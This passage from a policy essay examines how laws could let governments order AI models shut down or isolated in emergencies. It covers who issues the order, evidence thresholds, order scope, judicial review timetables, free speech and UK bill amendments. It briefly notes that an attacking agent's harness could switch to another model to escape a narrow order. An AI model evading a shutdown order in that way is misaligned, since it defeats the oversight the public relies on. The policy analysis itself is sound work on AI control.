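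India, which had 84 of the shutdowns in 2024, shows how safeguards can fail. Since 2017 its rules have required a senior official to give written reasons for each order and a committee to review it within five working days. The committee's members are senior civil servants, so one part of the government checks another. In 2020 the Supreme Court added that governments must publish their orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely. The following year, a parliamentary committee found that the national government kept no central record of shutdowns.

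Officials are likely to face similar temptations with AI, because they can stop a service by instructing a few companies, other people bear most of the consequences, and outsiders cannot easily check a claim about national security. Chinese developers did something very similar to the exam shutdowns when they switched off image recognition during the 2025 university entrance exams.

The analogy with internet shutdowns is limited, because most of them stop people from communicating, and a government gains nothing of that kind by disconnecting a model from a set of batteries. It would have much more to gain from shutting down a public chatbot during an election. A shutdown law for infrastructure should therefore require a threat to an essential service and expressly rule out orders based on the opinions a model expresses.

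### Who should give the order?

The more people an order affects, the more senior the person giving it should be, and the more people should have to agree to it. The grid company's engineers need nobody's permission to remove the battery tool. An energy regulator could reasonably order one operator to do the same. An order that takes a model away from every customer should come from a minister, preferably with a second minister's agreement, which Australia requires before its officials intervene in a company's systems.

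A UK government amendment, listed by Parliament in September, would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, use all the powers in Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This would help if the responsible Secretary of State could not be reached, but it would not provide a check on their use, because either minister could act alone.

An expert agency could decide instead. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. It acted without a court order and before anyone had established the cause. Even so, it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the aircraft, two days after China and one day after Europe. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, so grounding it meant doubting its own work.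 A government institute that had tested a model and found it safe might hesitate for the same reason.

Experts should therefore advise without having a veto. Before a wide order, the law could require the minister to get a short written opinion from the AI testing body about the model and another from the national control room about what would happen without it. If there were no time for either, the minister could issue an order lasting a few hours while officials got the opinions.

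### How much evidence is enough?

In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a person seeking a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. That standard is sensible when a judge has days to think, but it is too strict for a small, reversible step in an emergency.

In the worked example of the grid company, isolating the model was worthwhile if the chance of serious damage was above about 0.7%, while a full shutdown was the best choice only above 13%. The law could likewise require stronger evidence for a shutdown than for isolation. Reasonable suspicion, supported by odd battery readings, might justify isolating the model at one operator. To order a general shutdown, the minister should have to show that serious harm is likely and explain why isolation would not prevent it. But some threats are so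 severe that even a small chance of them would justify a shutdown, so the test should weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability.

Officials also need a way to obtain the evidence. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to it. Without that right, a minister may have to rely on the developer's account or a rival's complaint, with no time to check either.

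### How narrow should the order be?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order to withdraw all of a developer's models because one version misread electricity demand would have the same weakness.

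Perez explains that the ruling had little effect because the department withdrew the moratorium and issued a similar one. An appeals court held that the new moratorium did not violate the injunction, which covered only the original order. To prevent this, a shutdown law should forbid officials from reissuing a cancelled order without new evidence.

An order can also be too narrow. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its memory and tools. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another's, including a Chinese one. An order that names only the model may therefore do nothing to stop an attacking agent. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. That may be true of a harness copied onto many unknown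 computers, but the grid company's program runs on a server that its engineers can find. The order there could prohibit using any AI model to instruct the batteries until engineers have tested that model, which would also rule out an automatic switch to an untested one.

Regulators have sometimes removed a danger without taking the product out of use. In 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their automatic steering. The recall was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. The equivalent for a faulty AI model is an order to restore the previous version.

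The order should also specify what condition to leave the equipment in. The 737 MAX order, for example, let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Without such instructions, a shutdown can cause an accident. In Canada in 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, shut down its locomotive, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Engineers should be free to depart from a shutdown order if obeying it literally would cause an accident, as long as they report what they did and why.

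### A short order followed by a prompt review

The usual legal solution is to let officials issue a short-term order immediately and make them justify it soon afterwards. This lets them act when a blackout is minutes away and there is no time for a full hearing, while preventing the government from keeping a company's model offline for months without one.

American law already lets some officials act in an emergency without going to court first. Under the Clean Air Act, environmental officials normally ask a court to stop dangerous pollution, but if a lawsuit would take too long, they can issue their own order lasting up to 60 days. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court, which would be too slow for a power grid.

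For an order that affects every customer of a model, the timetable might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The minister issues a written order that names the danger, the function to stop and the conditions for restarting |
| Within 24 hours | The developer and affected operators respond, and the minister confirms, narrows or withdraws the order |
| Within 72 hours | A judge with a technical adviser reviews the evidence and can change or cancel the order |
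| After 7 days | The order lapses unless the judge approves a renewal |
| After 30 days | Any further renewal also needs the legislature's approval |

Who approves an order's renewal matters more than its exact time limit. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if whoever issued the order can also renew it, as the Department of Energy has repeatedly done with its orders for the Michigan coal plant.

A fixed end date also has a drawback, because the model may still be dangerous after seven days. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date. The FAA lifted it after 20 months, once the agency had specified the repairs that each aircraft needed before flying again. An AI order could combine the two approaches. It would end early if the developer proved that it had fixed the fault, and would continue past the fixed date only if a judge agreed that the danger remained.

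### What an injunction can and cannot do

A government could also ask a court to order the shutdown. Judges can act quickly and approve inventive measures. In 2011 the US Justice Department obtained a temporary order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals were using to steal banking details. The order let officials replace the criminals' control servers and send the infected machines a command to stop running the malware. But investigators first had to find the servers and work out how to take control, and Perez points out that a quick ruling cannot shorten that work.

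An injunction binds people and companies, so although English courts can restrain unidentified defendants, no court can bind an AI agent that has no owner within its reach. It can also be hard to tell whether a company has complied. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition software that it had developed from customers' pictures without proper consent. The agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement of compliance.

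A company may also obey the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. When a court told Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission on those purchases and added a warning screen that discouraged customers from continuing. The judge held the company in contempt, and an appeals court largely agreed. An AI developer that opposed a shutdown order could similarly withdraw the model version named in the order and offer a nearly identical one. Inspectors would notice this sooner than a judge busy with other cases.

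Under Perez's proposals, companies would have to maintain the means of stopping a system at each place where someone can halt it. Public authorities would have an emergency power over the infrastructure the system runs on, and backup arrangements would be in place for stops that fail. Combining these measures is better than relying on courts alone.

### Free speech and due process in the United States

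The First Amendment limits the government's control over speech, but it is unclear how much of an AI model it protects. Mark and Scher think it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use the model to write, but not its weights. They examined licensing and secrecy rules, not emergency orders. The main precedent is inconclusive. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. Courts sided with him, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, but the appeals court withdrew its decision for a rehearing that never took place.

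How strictly a court examines an order will probably depend on the order's purpose. In 1986 the Supreme Court let officials in New York State close a bookshop that was also a site of prostitution, because the closure was not aimed at the books. An order to stop a model from discharging batteries would similarly be aimed at what the model does to equipment rather than at speech. An order to withdraw a chatbot because of what it tells voters would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government can justify the strictest bans of this kind only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

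The June order falls between these cases. Officials were worried about attack code, which is closer to a tool than an opinion, but the order also cut users off from the models' harmless answers. Mark and Scher expect courts to tolerate access restrictions more readily if they come with proper procedures. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censorship system must keep any delay brief, lead to a prompt court decision and put the burden of proof on the government. A shutdown law that met those conditions would be much easier to defend.

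Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, supports the same conclusion. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a trainer after a racehorse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that they could act before a hearing, but held that the trainer was entitled to a prompt one afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary five days to answer a developer's request for reconsideration, but the Secretary would be reviewing their own decision. Mark and Scher regard due process as a minor obstacle to licensing, and advise lawmakers to define what rights a developer has and when they begin. A law could also define the rights of hospitals and grid companies, whose right to a hearing is otherwise doubtful because they only have a contract to use the model.

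### Appeals and secret directions in Britain

Critics of the British Bill have focused on who can overturn a minister's decision. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *3rd Report*, published on 1 July 2026, recommended an appeal on the merits. This would let a tribunal decide for itself whether the decision was right, whereas a judge in a judicial review mainly asks whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally.

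Lord Clement-Jones turned the recommendation into amendment 148A, which would let companies appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court that hears many challenges to official decisions. A company would have 28 days to appeal and would not have to pay a penalty while the tribunal considered the appeal. The tribunal could replace the minister's decision with its own. To protect national security, it could hear some evidence without the company or its lawyers present, and appoint someone else to represent the company's interests in those sessions.

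The amendment would let a company appeal against a formal finding that it disobeyed a direction, and against the resulting penalty, but not against the direction itself. A grid company given a mistaken direction could appeal only if it disobeyed first, risking a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Peers could make the right of appeal much more useful by extending it to directions, which would stay in force until the tribunal ruled. The committee and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, were still exchanging letters about the committee's report on 30 October, according to UK Parliament. As of 5 December, there were no reports that peers had added a merits appeal.

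The *7th Report* (2026) of the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, a Lords committee that checks how much law-making power a bill gives ministers, followed on 21 July. Clement-Jones's amendments in response would stop ministers from using regulations to change the eventual Act's rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for codes of practice, or its list of subjects that the government's periodic reports must cover. The amendments would make it harder for a later government to weaken the checks around the wider system without passing a new Act, but they would not limit a shutdown direction.

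MPs have also argued over secret directions. On 10 February Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesperson, asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even those the government had censored, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister, answered "Yes". But Narayan's letter of 19 February only described ways this "could" happen. According to UK Parliament records, Spencer raised the discrepancy on 24 February and asked how the minister could clarify or correct the answer. Spencer had a good point, because "could" leaves the choice to the government that wants the secrecy. Requiring the government to show every secret direction to a small committee of security-cleared parliamentarians within a few days would keep the minister's original promise.

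When a government orders an AI model to be disconnected, it could immediately announce which service has stopped and for how long, then explain its reasons more fully once the danger has passed. Such an announcement would rarely help attackers, although details of a newly discovered weakness could. Operators need more detail, and sooner, because engineers who do not know why they had to disconnect a model cannot judge whether its replacement has the same fault.

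### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Officials can make a sensible decision that later looks unnecessary. In the worked example, isolating the model was clearly right, even though the damage would probably never have happened. If the grid company could claim compensation only by proving that officials had been careless, it would usually have to pay for a precaution that protected everybody.

American law would probably leave most customers without compensation. In *Omnia* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a company had a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the company's property and owed it nothing. A hospital that lost a hosted model would be in much the same position. In Britain, new clause 12 offered compensation only to data centre operators, and only if officials stepped in. Losses can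 also outlast the order. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

A fairer scheme would repay operators for the documented cost of moving to a fallback, whether or not the order turned out to be necessary. In the example, isolation prevents far more damage than its £20 million cost, so the country would still benefit if the state paid all of it. The government could recover the money from the developer if the developer's negligence had caused the emergency, and compensate the developer if a judge found the order had no proper basis. Operators without a tested fallback could receive less, to discourage them from relying on the state instead of preparing.

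Compensation could also make officials too cautious. A minister who had to pay £20 million from the department's own budget might wait another hour for better evidence while the batteries drained. The money should therefore come from a central emergency fund.
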